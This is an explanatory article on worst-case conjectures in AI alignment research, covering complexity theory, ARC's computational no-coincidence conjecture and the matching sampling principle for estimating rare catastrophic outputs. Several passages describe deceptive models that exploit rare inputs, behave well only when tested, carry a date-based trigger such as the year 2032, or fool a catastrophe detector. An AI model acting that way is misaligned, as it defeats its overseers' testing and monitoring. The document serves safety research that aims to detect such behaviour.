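# Worst-case conjectures in AI alignment and the typical behavior of trained models

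## What a worst-case statement says about an AI system

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most of it is experimental work in which researchers train a model, test it, and report how often it misbehaved. A smaller group works more like mathematicians. They state exact conjectures about neural networks, or about simpler computing devices, and want them to hold for every member of some class. Such a conjecture is a worst-case statement, because even the worst member of the class has to satisfy it. An average-case statement is weaker because it only has to hold on average, or for most members, under a stated probability distribution.

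Researchers disagree about whether worst-case claims are worth pursuing, and much of the argument concerns the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on formal explanations of neural networks. ARC's researchers abandon an algorithm once they see any plausible way it could eventually fail, and they concede that this may make them miss methods that exploit structure in realistic models.

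### Networks, training and circuits

A neural network is a function whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers called parameters or weights, written together as θ. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, replaces any negative results with zero and passes the new list to the next layer. One test network in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* has four such layers of 256 units each, with 327,680 weights in total. Large language models have many billions. The layout of the layers is called the network's architecture, and each setting of θ gives a different network with the same architecture.

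Training sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, measures the network's error on a batch of examples, adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Because the error is an average over examples, training can fail to control rare outputs that would do great harm, according to ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*.

Theorists often prefer to reason about logic circuits. A circuit passes a string of bits through gates such as AND, OR and NOT, connected without loops, to produce an output. Its size is the number of gates. Circuits are a good stand-in for neural networks because a large enough circuit can reproduce any computation of fixed length, including a pass through a neural network on digital hardware.

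### Checking a claim about every input

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Does this circuit output 1 on some input?" is in NP, and the certificate is such an input. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short certificate of this kind. "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" is in coNP, and the certificate for a "no" is an input on which the circuit outputs 1.

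If an output of 1 is harmful, a circuit is safe when it outputs 0 on every input. An engineer who finds a bad input can show anyone that the guarantee is false, but one who searches and finds none has no comparable evidence that it is true. Trying every input takes 2ⁿ runs for n bits, and nobody knows a form of short certificate that exists for every safe circuit. Such a certificate would make NP equal to coNP, which most complexity theorists believe are different, though nobody has proved it.

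Checking a claim about every input can be hard even for simple systems. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, starts from the well-known fact that deciding whether two logic circuits give the same output on every input is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in coNP. Checking tiny neural networks is at least as hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a logical formula in a network that reads a single number and has layers only three units wide. Each true-or-false assignment to the formula's variables corresponds to one input, and the network's output there is how many of the formula's conditions the assignment violates. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the output is above zero at all of those inputs, so a fast general method for checking such claims would give a fast way to solve every problem in coNP.

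A verifier is a fast algorithm that reads an object, such as a circuit, together with an extra string π, and accepts or rejects. ARC calls the string advice, or an explanation, and it is meant to point out structure that the verifier would not find unaided. Textbooks use "advice" differently. In the standard class P/poly, which *Going deep, reaching further* (2026) defines, all inputs of a given length share a single advice string, whereas ARC allows a different string for each circuit or network. A conjecture may also assert only that good advice exists, without giving a way to find it.

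### Random sampling and the single bad input

The ordinary way to measure a network's average behavior, and the baseline for any rival method, is to run the network on k randomly drawn inputs and average the results. The typical error is σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the outputs. For a property that holds half the time, σ is 0.5, so 100 samples give an error of about five percentage points and 10,000 samples about half a point. The error shrinks slowly, but the formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so 10,000 samples work as well for a network with a thousand input bits as for one with twenty.

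Sampling is unreliable for detecting rare events. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and fails on exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, its average failure rate is about one in a million. The claim that it never fails is false, even though it fails on fewer than one input in 100,000.

A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs will miss the bad one about 99% of the time. With 100,000 inputs, the chance of missing it is still 91%, and with 1,048,576 random draws, repeats allowed, it is 37%. Yet the tester's estimate of the *average* looks very accurate. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that opens on only one combination. Someone who guesses, without trying the lock, that it opens 0% of the time is almost exactly right. For the 20-bit network, a guess of zero is off by about 0.000001. An average over 10,000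 samples has a typical error of about 0.00001, ten times larger, and it takes about a million samples to match the accuracy of the guess.

With 20 bits, the tester can try every input. With 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ inputs, and a machine that tests a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

A sensible estimate of risk can exist even where a guarantee is infeasible. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a family of functions, half with no bad input and half with exactly one, for which it is computationally hard to tell which half a given function belongs to. For a function with N possible inputs, ARC regards 1/(2N) as a reasonable estimate of the failure rate, although the true rate is always either zero or 1/N. For 20-bit inputs, the estimate is about one in two million. Much of ARC's work aims at estimates of this kind, and it is worst-case in the sense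 that the estimating method should work on every network.

The one-in-a-million figure also depends on who supplies the inputs. If somebody who knows the bad input types it in, the network fails every time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies probabilities too small for sampling to detect, because a shift in the inputs between testing and use can make such failures much more likely. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a budget of a billion runs and a catastrophe with a probability below one in a billion, and describes the subject as worst-case behavior for this reason.

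### What "for all" ranges over

"Worst-case" is therefore an incomplete description until one knows which class the claim covers. The claims in this debate range over at least five.

| "For all" ranges over | Sample worst-case statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | On every input, this network's output is harmless. | One input with a harmful output |
| Networks (settings of θ) | For every θ in this architecture, some short advice lets an estimator match random sampling. | One set of weights for which no short advice is enough |
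| Architectures | For every architecture, there is such an estimator. | One architecture on which every estimator falls short |
| Training procedures | For every training procedure, a second procedure of similar cost produces the advice. | One way of training for which no such second procedure exists |
| Questions about one network | Given its advice, the estimator matches sampling on every question about this network. | One question on which it does worse |

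A single conjecture can be worst-case in one of these places and average-case in another, so calling it "worst-case" describes only part of it. ARC's matching sampling principle, as stated in *Competing with sampling*, covers all architectures and all settings of θ, but requires accuracy only on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. The conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* is that there exists a verifier that accepts every circuit with a certain very surprising property when given the right advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

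The order of the quantifiers also matters. "For every network there is a fast algorithm that outputs its failure rate" is trivially true, since for each network some algorithm prints the right number. "There is one fast algorithm that outputs the failure rate of every network" is a stronger claim, and it is almost certainly false if it means the exact rate.

### Random, trained and worst-case weights

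People on both sides of the debate tend to run together networks whose weights have very different origins.

Some results concern networks with random weights, drawn independently from a bell curve. Every network starts out this way, before training gives it structure. ARC began with these networks because, as Hilton explains, they have no structure for an estimator to find, whereas an estimator for a trained model has to find and exploit a great deal of it.

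A typical trained model is a network that got its weights from gradient descent in the ordinary way. Methods designed for random weights can't be applied to such a model without changes. ARC's estimator for random networks starts by approximating the activity in each layer with a bell curve, and it tracks only the simplest departures from that curve. Training can make more complicated departures matter much more.

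Worst-case weights are the ones somebody would choose to make the network as hard as possible to analyze. *Competing with sampling* treats them as a limiting case of training, in which the training algorithm has unlimited computing power and can select the worst possible weights θ. A more concrete example is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that the code reveals nothing useful beyond its input-output behavior. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that if someone could do this to a model's weights, standard analysis of its internals would be hopeless in the worst case.

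Evidence about one of these does not automatically transfer to another. A theorem about all weights covers trained models, but a theorem about 99% of random weights does not, because trained models are so rare among random draws that they could all sit in the remaining 1%. "Average-case" in this literature often means "on average over random weights", which differs from "typical of what training produces". *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* states that even a perfect calculation of the catastrophe rate of a random network would give a terrible estimate for a trained one. Similarly, a proof that some network cannot be analyzed by any method refutes a claim about all networks, but does not by itself show whether anyone will ever train a network like that.

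### The objections and the reply

Computer scientists debated worst-case analysis long before AI alignment was a field. Roughgarden (2018), in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, calls it the dominant way of judging algorithms in theoretical computer science. It is appealing because users with a good guarantee for every input don't need to know which inputs they will meet. The same survey discusses the simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The method routinely handles problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty devised contrived problems on which its running time grows exponentially. The first method with a good worst-case guarantee was uncompetitive in practice. Similarly, when Shamir (2016) wrote *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, most theoretical results implied that neural networks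 are hard to train in the worst case over data distributions, although practitioners were training them successfully every day.

Critics of the alignment conjectures make three objections:

- The conjectures are probably false, because one ingenious counterexample is enough to sink a claim that allows no exceptions.
- Even if they are true, they may be too strong for anyone to prove.
- They may be irrelevant, because the cases that make them hard are contrived objects that ordinary training never produces.

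Defenders reply that rare exceptions still matter because a deceptive model or a hostile user will look for them. Roughgarden leaves room for this reply. He calls it "rather paranoid" to treat every input as an adversary's choice, but exempts cryptography, where the adversary is real. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris argues that worst-case reasoning also suits AI systems whenever something is optimizing against their designers. He warns against confusing that situation with one in which most of the available outcomes happen to be bad. If training picked at random among policies and half of them were safe, the chance of a safe one would be 50%, and worst-case reasoning would be inappropriate.

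## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's researchers believe that surprising facts about a network's behavior have explanations in its internals. In 2023 they stated a simpler version of this belief, about logic circuits, as a precise conjecture. Eric Neyman of ARC published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The idea behind the conjecture comes from an essay on how mathematicians judge unproved claims.

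### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians are almost certain that π is a normal number, which means that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. But nobody can prove this, or even rule out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, explains the confidence in two steps. First, a bias in the digits would need a reason. Second, almost any reason Gowers can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits, and computers had found no sign of a pattern in the 62.8 trillion digits calculated by the time of the essay. The first step rests on what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it.

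The number e^(π√163) is a good example. It begins 262537412640768743.99999999999925, and number theory explains why a number built from e, π and a square root is, surprisingly, within a trillionth of an integer. The number has a natural expansion whose first two terms are the integers 640,320³ and 744, and all the other terms are extremely small.

The reason a mathematical statement is true can be understood without a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. When Neyman wrote, mathematicians understood informally why this should be true, but the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

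In the same essay, Gowers states a closely related principle, that a surprising statement will not be true unless it is true for a reason, but he restricts it to sufficiently natural statements. He spends a good part of the essay on what "natural" could mean. ARC's conjecture has no such restriction and covers every circuit of a certain kind, including circuits that no mathematician would find interesting.

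### The formal statement

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that read 3n bits and output 3n bits. Every gate in such a circuit can be undone, so the circuit as a whole merely shuffles the 2³ⁿ possible strings. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that also ends in n zeros. (This P is unrelated to the complexity class P.)

ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

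- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

Neyman thinks the exact definition of "random" matters little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their bits well, but gives a concrete one. The circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen wires and computes a randomly chosen one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

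The first condition is a worst-case statement because it allows no exceptions among the circuits with property P. No single circuit could refute it, however, because "polynomial" leaves the constants open. To refute it, someone would have to show that every verifier meeting the second condition fails on infinitely many circuits of increasing size. The second condition is an average-case statement about random circuits, so V may wrongly accept circuits that lack property P, provided that they are rare.

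### How surprising property P is

A random reversible circuit is supposed to behave like a random permutation of its 2³ⁿ strings. Computer scientists conjecture that this is so, in the sense that no efficient test can tell the two apart, once the depth is a little more than proportional to n. For a truly random permutation the chance of property P is easy to estimate. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, since the other 2n bits are free. Each of them has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of landing on an output that ends in n zeros, so on average 2ⁿ of them do. If the cases are roughly independent, the chance that none does is

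(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, one would expect 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of finding none is about one in 10^445.

That probability is small even compared with the number of circuits. With n = 20, Neyman's recipe gives circuits with 60 wires and 8,000 gates, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 of them. A random permutation of the same size has property P with probability about one in 10^455,000. If each circuit were an independent random permutation, one would not expect any of them to have P.

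Some circuits do have property P. One is the circuit that flips every bit, made of 3n NOT gates side by side, which turns n final zeros into n final ones. For n = 20, the recipe produces a circuit of this kind if every gate in the first layer flips its three bits and all later gates do nothing. The chance of that is about one in 10^37,000, which is still more than 10^400,000 times the chance that a random permutation has P. So when a circuit has property P, special structure is a far more likely cause than luck. Under the conjecture, a short advice string is also always enough to identify that structure. In ARC's experiments with small circuits that have property P, the structure responsible was obvious at a glance. Critics doubt that this continues as the circuits grow, and suspect that some large circuits have the property by accident.

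The comparison with the number of circuits takes the place of Gowers's appeal to naturalness. Hilton proposed using the complexity of the statement in reply to a reader who thought that only mathematical taste can separate meaningful patterns from arbitrary ones. For example, 10 bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each should occur 1% of the time, about 10 of them will occur, and none of those needs a reason. A reason is needed when a coincidence is so improbable that even one occurrence among all the candidates would be very unlikely.

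### Versions that ARC discarded

ARC first tried the idea on graphs. Take three groups of n vertices and join each pair from different groups with probability about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, this gives about three million edges and a million triangles, and the number of triangles rarely differs from a million by more than a few thousand. ARC's threshold for an outrageous coincidence was a number of triangles that grows slightly faster than n^1.75, which is ten million here. For large n, a bell-curve approximation predicts that none of the possible graphs reach this threshold. The verifier had to run in time proportional to the number of edges, because with polynomial time it could just count the triangles.

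This version is true, but for a relatively uninteresting reason. The three sets of edges can be written as tables of zeros and ones, and multiplying the tables together and adding up the diagonal gives the number of triangles. A standard inequality shows that a large surplus of triangles must come from either abnormal edge counts, which the verifier can detect without advice, or an unusually strong pattern in one table, such as two sets of vertices with far more edges between them than expected. The advice describes the pattern, and the verifier confirms it in one pass over the edges. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to the permanent, a quantity that is very hard to compute from a matrix. ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough and moved on to circuits.

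The first circuit version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This version had two faults. First, random circuits of this sort do not behave like random functions. Most deep ones compute a constant, always 0 or always 1, so it is not surprising when one always outputs 1. Second, even with a better choice of random circuits, a verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random or pseudorandom inputs, and accept if every output is 1. It would accept every circuit with the property, and with seven such tests it would accept a random function less than 1% of the time.

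ARC then gave the circuits 2n input bits and n output bits, and changed the property to never outputting all zeros. A random function produces each output string about 2ⁿ times, so it is as unlikely to miss a particular string entirely as it is to satisfy property P. Sampling no longer helps, because a verifier would need about 2ⁿ random inputs, or around 10¹⁵ for n = 50, to find one that the circuit maps to all zeros. But random circuits of this shape still do not behave like random functions.

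Reversible circuits solve that problem because a permutation cannot collapse to a constant. The choice of gates still matters, because a circuit built only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always sends the all-zeros input to itself. No such circuit has property P, so a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture. Neyman's recipe avoids this by drawing from all 40,320 three-bit gates. ARC would revise the statement if somebody found a sampling trick that made it trivial. Its researchers think an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

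### Why the conjecture stops at 99%

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is as hard as any problem in coNP. The proof starts from an arbitrary circuit D that reads n bits and outputs one bit. It splits 3n bits into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, and defines a circuit C that changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Applying C twice restores the input, so C is reversible. An input ends in n zeros when z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1 for some x, C leaves any such input with that x unchanged, so the output also ends in n zeros. If D outputs 0 on every input, C turns z from all zeros to all ones for every such input. So C has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" where the construction gives "unsatisfiable".) A fast test for property P would therefore also decide whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input, which is the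 coNP-complete safety question.

Suppose that V had to reject every circuit without property P, which is the sensible reading of "100%". V would then accept some short advice for exactly the circuits with property P. That advice would be a short certificate of the kind coNP-complete questions are thought to lack, and NP would equal coNP. If NP does equal coNP, property P has short certificates, and a verifier that checks them satisfies the conjecture, given that far fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property. Disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and so that P ≠ NP.

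ARC's researchers share the usual view that NP and coNP are different. They regard letting the verifier make mistakes on 1% of circuits as a large concession, because 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. For example, a long random string of bits almost always has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but a few strings don't. With this allowance, the verifier can accept any circuit that looks at all structured in a relevant way. It could start by accepting every circuit whose mix of gate types is far from what chance would give.

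Neyman's example of an unavoidable mistake shows how much easier this is. Imagine a circuit that ignores its first n wires and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled wires end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of still ending in n zeros after the scrambling. The expected number that do is therefore one, and the chance that none do, which gives the circuit property P, is about 1/e, or 37%. Nothing visible separates the circuits with property P from the rest, yet a verifier that may never be wrong would have to tell them apart. ARC's verifier can accept them all because they ignore n wires, which hardly any random circuit does. It is therefore less like a proof checker than a test for features that might plausibly give a circuit property P.

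### De Bona's amplification

ARC chose the 99% figure for convenience, and De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asks how far one can raise it. De Bona starts from a slightly weaker conjecture, in which V has to reject 99% of the random circuits that lack property P. The two conjectures are equivalent if P is rare. Hilton thinks P is very likely rare, and that ARC would otherwise have to abandon the conjecture because P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

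The construction uses the verifier's false positives, which are circuits that lack property P but that V accepts with some advice. Whether a circuit is a false positive is an NP question, since the advice and an input that violates P together form a certificate. Whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so every NP question can be translated into it. There is therefore a fast procedure f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.

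The new verifier takes two advice strings and accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). It still accepts every circuit that has property P. Such a circuit is not a false positive, so f(C) also has property P, and V accepts f(C) with suitable advice. If C is a false positive, then f(C) lacks property P and V may reject it. Suppose that V does so for a fraction δ of the false positives. Their share then falls from 1% to (1 − δ) × 1%, and after m rounds to (1 − δ)^m × 1%. With δ = 0.1, it takes 22 rounds to bring the share just under 0.1%.

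The argument depends on δ being above zero, which De Bona has to assume. V rejects 99% of random circuits without property P, but the circuits that f produces are not random. They might all have the kind of structure that V accepts, in which case the second check would catch nothing. De Bona finds the assumption reasonable because a translation that passes through some unrelated problem should remove that structure. Hilton found the amplified conjecture plausible but saw no reason yet to believe the assumption.

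Amplification also slows the verifier. For any fixed error rate ε, the new verifier still runs in polynomial time, but each round can raise the running time to a higher power, and De Bona's bound grows exponentially as 1/ε increases. If the running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), one could push the error rate below the probability of drawing any single circuit, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. The verifier would then make no mistakes, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC took this as a reason to distrust a stronger assumption that De Bona had also considered. De Bona is inclined to think that the conjecture is false, but amplification supports this only indirectly, because it is unclear how much less believable the amplified version is.

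### Random neural networks as a test bed

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a class of neural networks that could replace reversible circuits in the conjecture. Random members of a suitable class must behave like random functions, which ARC's ordinary circuits did not. In particular, a network's outputs on different inputs should be nearly independent.

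Whether they are depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit's value. Dunbar and Aaronson study networks with weights drawn at random from a bell curve, scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. They show that the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs decays exponentially with depth if and only if the activation function averages to zero over a standard bell curve. Otherwise the correlation settles at a positive value.

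The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so its average output is positive. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for almost every input, much like the deep circuits that compute a constant. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU's output prevents this by making the average zero, and each layer then multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73. The S-shaped function tanh needs no correction because its positive and negative halves cancel.

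The theorem covers only a fixed set of inputs, no two of which are multiples of each other. It relies on a physics-style approximation that drops terms of order 1/n², where n is the network's width. The width typically has to grow exponentially with the depth to make the outputs almost independent, so in a network of manageable size the remaining dependence is only polynomially small. Gay, He, Kocurek and O'Donnell proved in 2025 that it is exponentially small for reversible circuits, which Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge as an advantage of the circuits.

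Dunbar and Aaronson also state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of +1s and −1s produces an output whose n entries are all negative. As before, the conjecture is that some verifier accepts every network with the property, given the right advice, and rejects 99% of random networks. They say they are "agnostic" about whether it is true.

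As written, the property does not seem rare enough. If the outputs behave like independent random values, each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing all negative entries, so the expected number of such inputs is one. As with the idle wires, the chance of none is then about 37%. A verifier cannot accept 37% of random networks and also reject 99% of them, so the statement would fail for a reason unrelated to explanations. This is easy to fix by restricting the property to the first n/2 outputs, which raises the expected number of such inputs to 2^(n/2) and makes the chance of none as extreme as in ARC's version. Dunbar and Aaronson contribute a candidate class of networks and a criterion for choosing the activation function, neither of which is evidence for or against the conjecture.

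### The missing link to trained networks

Even a repaired version of the conjecture would be about networks with random weights, while ARC wants explanations of typical trained models. A reader of Neyman's post objected that ARC should show that its abstract conjecture implies or is equivalent to the concrete result it wants.

The reader sketched a more direct conjecture. It starts with a computable process that generates text with some regularity. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, has the surprising property if its average loss (prediction error) on that text is low. The conjecture would be that some verifier accepts every transformer with this property, given suitable advice, and that for 99% of all transformers no advice makes it accept. This is closer to what ARC cares about, because the surprising fact Neyman wants to explain about a model like GPT-4 is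 that its loss is far lower than a random network's.

However, the sketch probably has the same weakness as ARC's first circuit version. Because random sampling is good at estimating averages, a verifier could ignore the advice, run the transformer on a few thousand generated texts and accept if the loss is low. The reader anticipated this and replied that a small number of inputs cannot disprove a claim about an average. That is true of a fixed list of texts, because a transformer could do badly on those and well everywhere else. But ARC gave up its own version partly because a verifier could use pseudorandom inputs, which seem to be just as much of a problem here.

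*A computational no-coincidence principle*, a post by Neyman, connects the conjecture to trained networks only loosely. ARC's belief that trained networks have explanations and its belief in the conjecture both follow from the informal principle that surprising structure has a reason, but the post does not derive anything about trained networks from the conjecture. Researchers had disagreed with ARC about the principle without resolving the dispute, and the formal statement gave them a precise claim they could try to refute. A refutation might lead ARC to doubt its belief about trained networks and change its research direction. A proof would support that belief less than it might seem to, because a verifier could satisfy the conjecture using advice that has no natural reading as an explanation. A proof would also leave open how to find the advice.

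Another reader raised a doubt that a proof of the conjecture would not settle. The reader argued that a language model achieves much of its low loss by absorbing a large number of facts, so an explanation of that loss might amount to a compressed lookup table. ARC answered that an explanation would include regularities such as "Obama" usually following "Barack", and admitted that its picture was incomplete. The reader replied that such explanations might exist but be of little use for alignment, where the hard part is recognizing which outputs are catastrophic.

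As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, and ARC suspects that, if true, it does not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC had already stopped working on it directly when Neyman published it. During 2025, ARC refocused its research on outperforming random sampling, a goal its staff described as more concrete and more directly tied to applications. On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had refuted a different ARC conjecture, a strengthened form of the matching sampling principle. That result concerns how accurate estimators can be and has no bearing on the claim about reversible circuits.

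The informal principle is still part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) plans. A June 2026 ARC overview applies it to a random reversible circuit that leaves every input unchanged, and to a neural network whose behavior is many standard deviations from what an estimator for random networks predicts. In both cases ARC expects a structural reason. The overview acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

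## The matching sampling principle, for all networks and for trained ones

ARC's goal of outperforming random sampling rests on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle (MSP). Roughly, the conjecture is that an algorithm given suitable advice can deduce a network's average behavior from its internals at least as accurately as random sampling can estimate it in the same computing time. ARC is interested in averages because of a plan for training models that almost never do anything catastrophic.

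### Estimating the rate of catastrophes

The plan in ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts with a detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A developer might build one from several copies of a strong language model that investigate each output together. The detector could be much slower than the model, so running it on every output after release may be impractical. The developer instead uses it in training, where one process searches for an input distribution with a high catastrophe rate and another adjusts the model to lower that rate. Both processes need to estimate the rate, and doing so by random sampling is very slow when catastrophes are rare.

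A model smarter than the detector could also fool it. ARC hopes to address this separately by flagging outputs that look good for unusual reasons, but nobody has yet stated this idea as a precise conjecture.

Hilton illustrates the need for estimates with a model that infers the current year from clues and behaves well unless it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behavior, testers would have to forge convincing news articles from 2032, and an intelligent model would detect inconsistencies. With a good estimator, they could instead fill in the president's name and other details at random, so that a tiny fraction of the documents would be convincing. The estimator could then detect from the model's internals that this fraction leads to bad behavior. It might find three neurons that each check one detail and together trigger that behavior, even though nobody has an input that activates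 all three.

In ARC's numerical example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model and the detector shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in all.

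Those figures are only orders of magnitude, because a million runs may well miss a one-in-a-million condition. A careful tester might use 100 million runs per condition, which would estimate each rate to within about 10% and the product to within about 17%. That makes 300 million runs in total, whereas direct sampling would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ for the same accuracy.

The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. An estimator therefore needs an account of the model's structure that includes the important correlations. ARC imagines an explanation written in a formal language, which an algorithm turns into an estimate. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and ARC does not expect people to read it.

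### The statement and its repair

In the formal statement, M_θ is a function that turns n uniformly random bits into a number. For the plan above, M_θ would be the model and the detector combined. M_θ can begin with a generative network that turns the random bits into realistic inputs, so the uniform distribution is less restrictive than it looks.

ARC's first version of the MSP is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every setting of the weights θ, there is an advice string π, at most proportional in length to θ, such that, for every tolerance ε > 0:

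- G(θ, π, ε) takes time at most proportional to 1/ε² runs of M_θ;
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ's output;
- it is mechanistic, a term that ARC explains informally.

The estimator is compared with averaging over 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, it gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and its error may be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation, which is the typical error of an average over 10,000 samples.

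The estimator is quantified before the weights, so it can't have the answers for particular networks built in. The advice is quantified after the weights but before the tolerance, so a single explanation has to work for every computing budget. ARC limits the explanation's length partly because it wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights, using a similar amount of computation. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its own description could hold.

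This version has an obvious flaw. The advice can simply state the network's average output, and the estimator can print it.

ARC's repair gives the function a second input c, called the context, and has the estimator answer a separate question for each context. For a language model, c might be the first half of a prompt and x the second half, with the estimator predicting the average result over all second halves. The advice may depend on the weights but not on c. The error bound becomes

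E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs. If contexts are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages to know, and no string the size of a network could list them. With 10-bit contexts there are only 1,024, and the advice for a large network could still contain them all. But the principle covers every architecture, including those with far too many contexts to list.

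The estimator needs to be accurate only on average over contexts c. ARC could not require accuracy on every context, because an architecture can treat c as a program and run it. For such an architecture, the estimator would have to predict the average output of even the worst possible program without any advice about that program.

*Competing with sampling* shows that an estimator for one architecture would be enough to cover every architecture. The weights of that architecture are the code of a program that runs for at most a million steps. Any other architecture with given weights can be rewritten as a program that is longer only by a constant, so an estimator for programs would handle it too. The tolerance is also almost redundant. A new architecture can run M_θ on m inputs and output the average. Its variance is 1/m times that of M_θ, so matching one sample of the new architecture amounts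 to matching m samples of the old one. ARC says "almost" because the argument needs one estimator that works for every m.

### What "mechanistic" excludes

Random sampling meets the time limit, and its average error equals the error bound, so the MSP would be trivially true without the third condition. The MSP's content therefore depends on a word in that condition that has no formal definition.

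ARC explains the word "mechanistic" with an example. Suppose the advice contains only a crude argument that the average output is 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs, or about 0.0001 when n is 20. It counts the 100 outputs it has computed and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest, because nothing in the advice connects the tested inputs to the untested ones.

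If the network outputs 1 everywhere, this estimate is badly wrong. The variance is then zero, so the error bound allows no error, and ARC has to maintain that some short explanation of the constant output exists. This is the no-coincidence principle applied to networks. However, the repaired error bound does not require the advice to contain a reason. The bare assertion "always 1" would satisfy both numerical conditions, since the answer is the same in every context, and only the informal condition rules it out.

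ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the rule that one should never assume any object's unexamined behavior resembles its examined behavior. The rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. The aim is to avoid trusting even a component's past behavior, because a deceptive model could have components that behave well only on the tested inputs.

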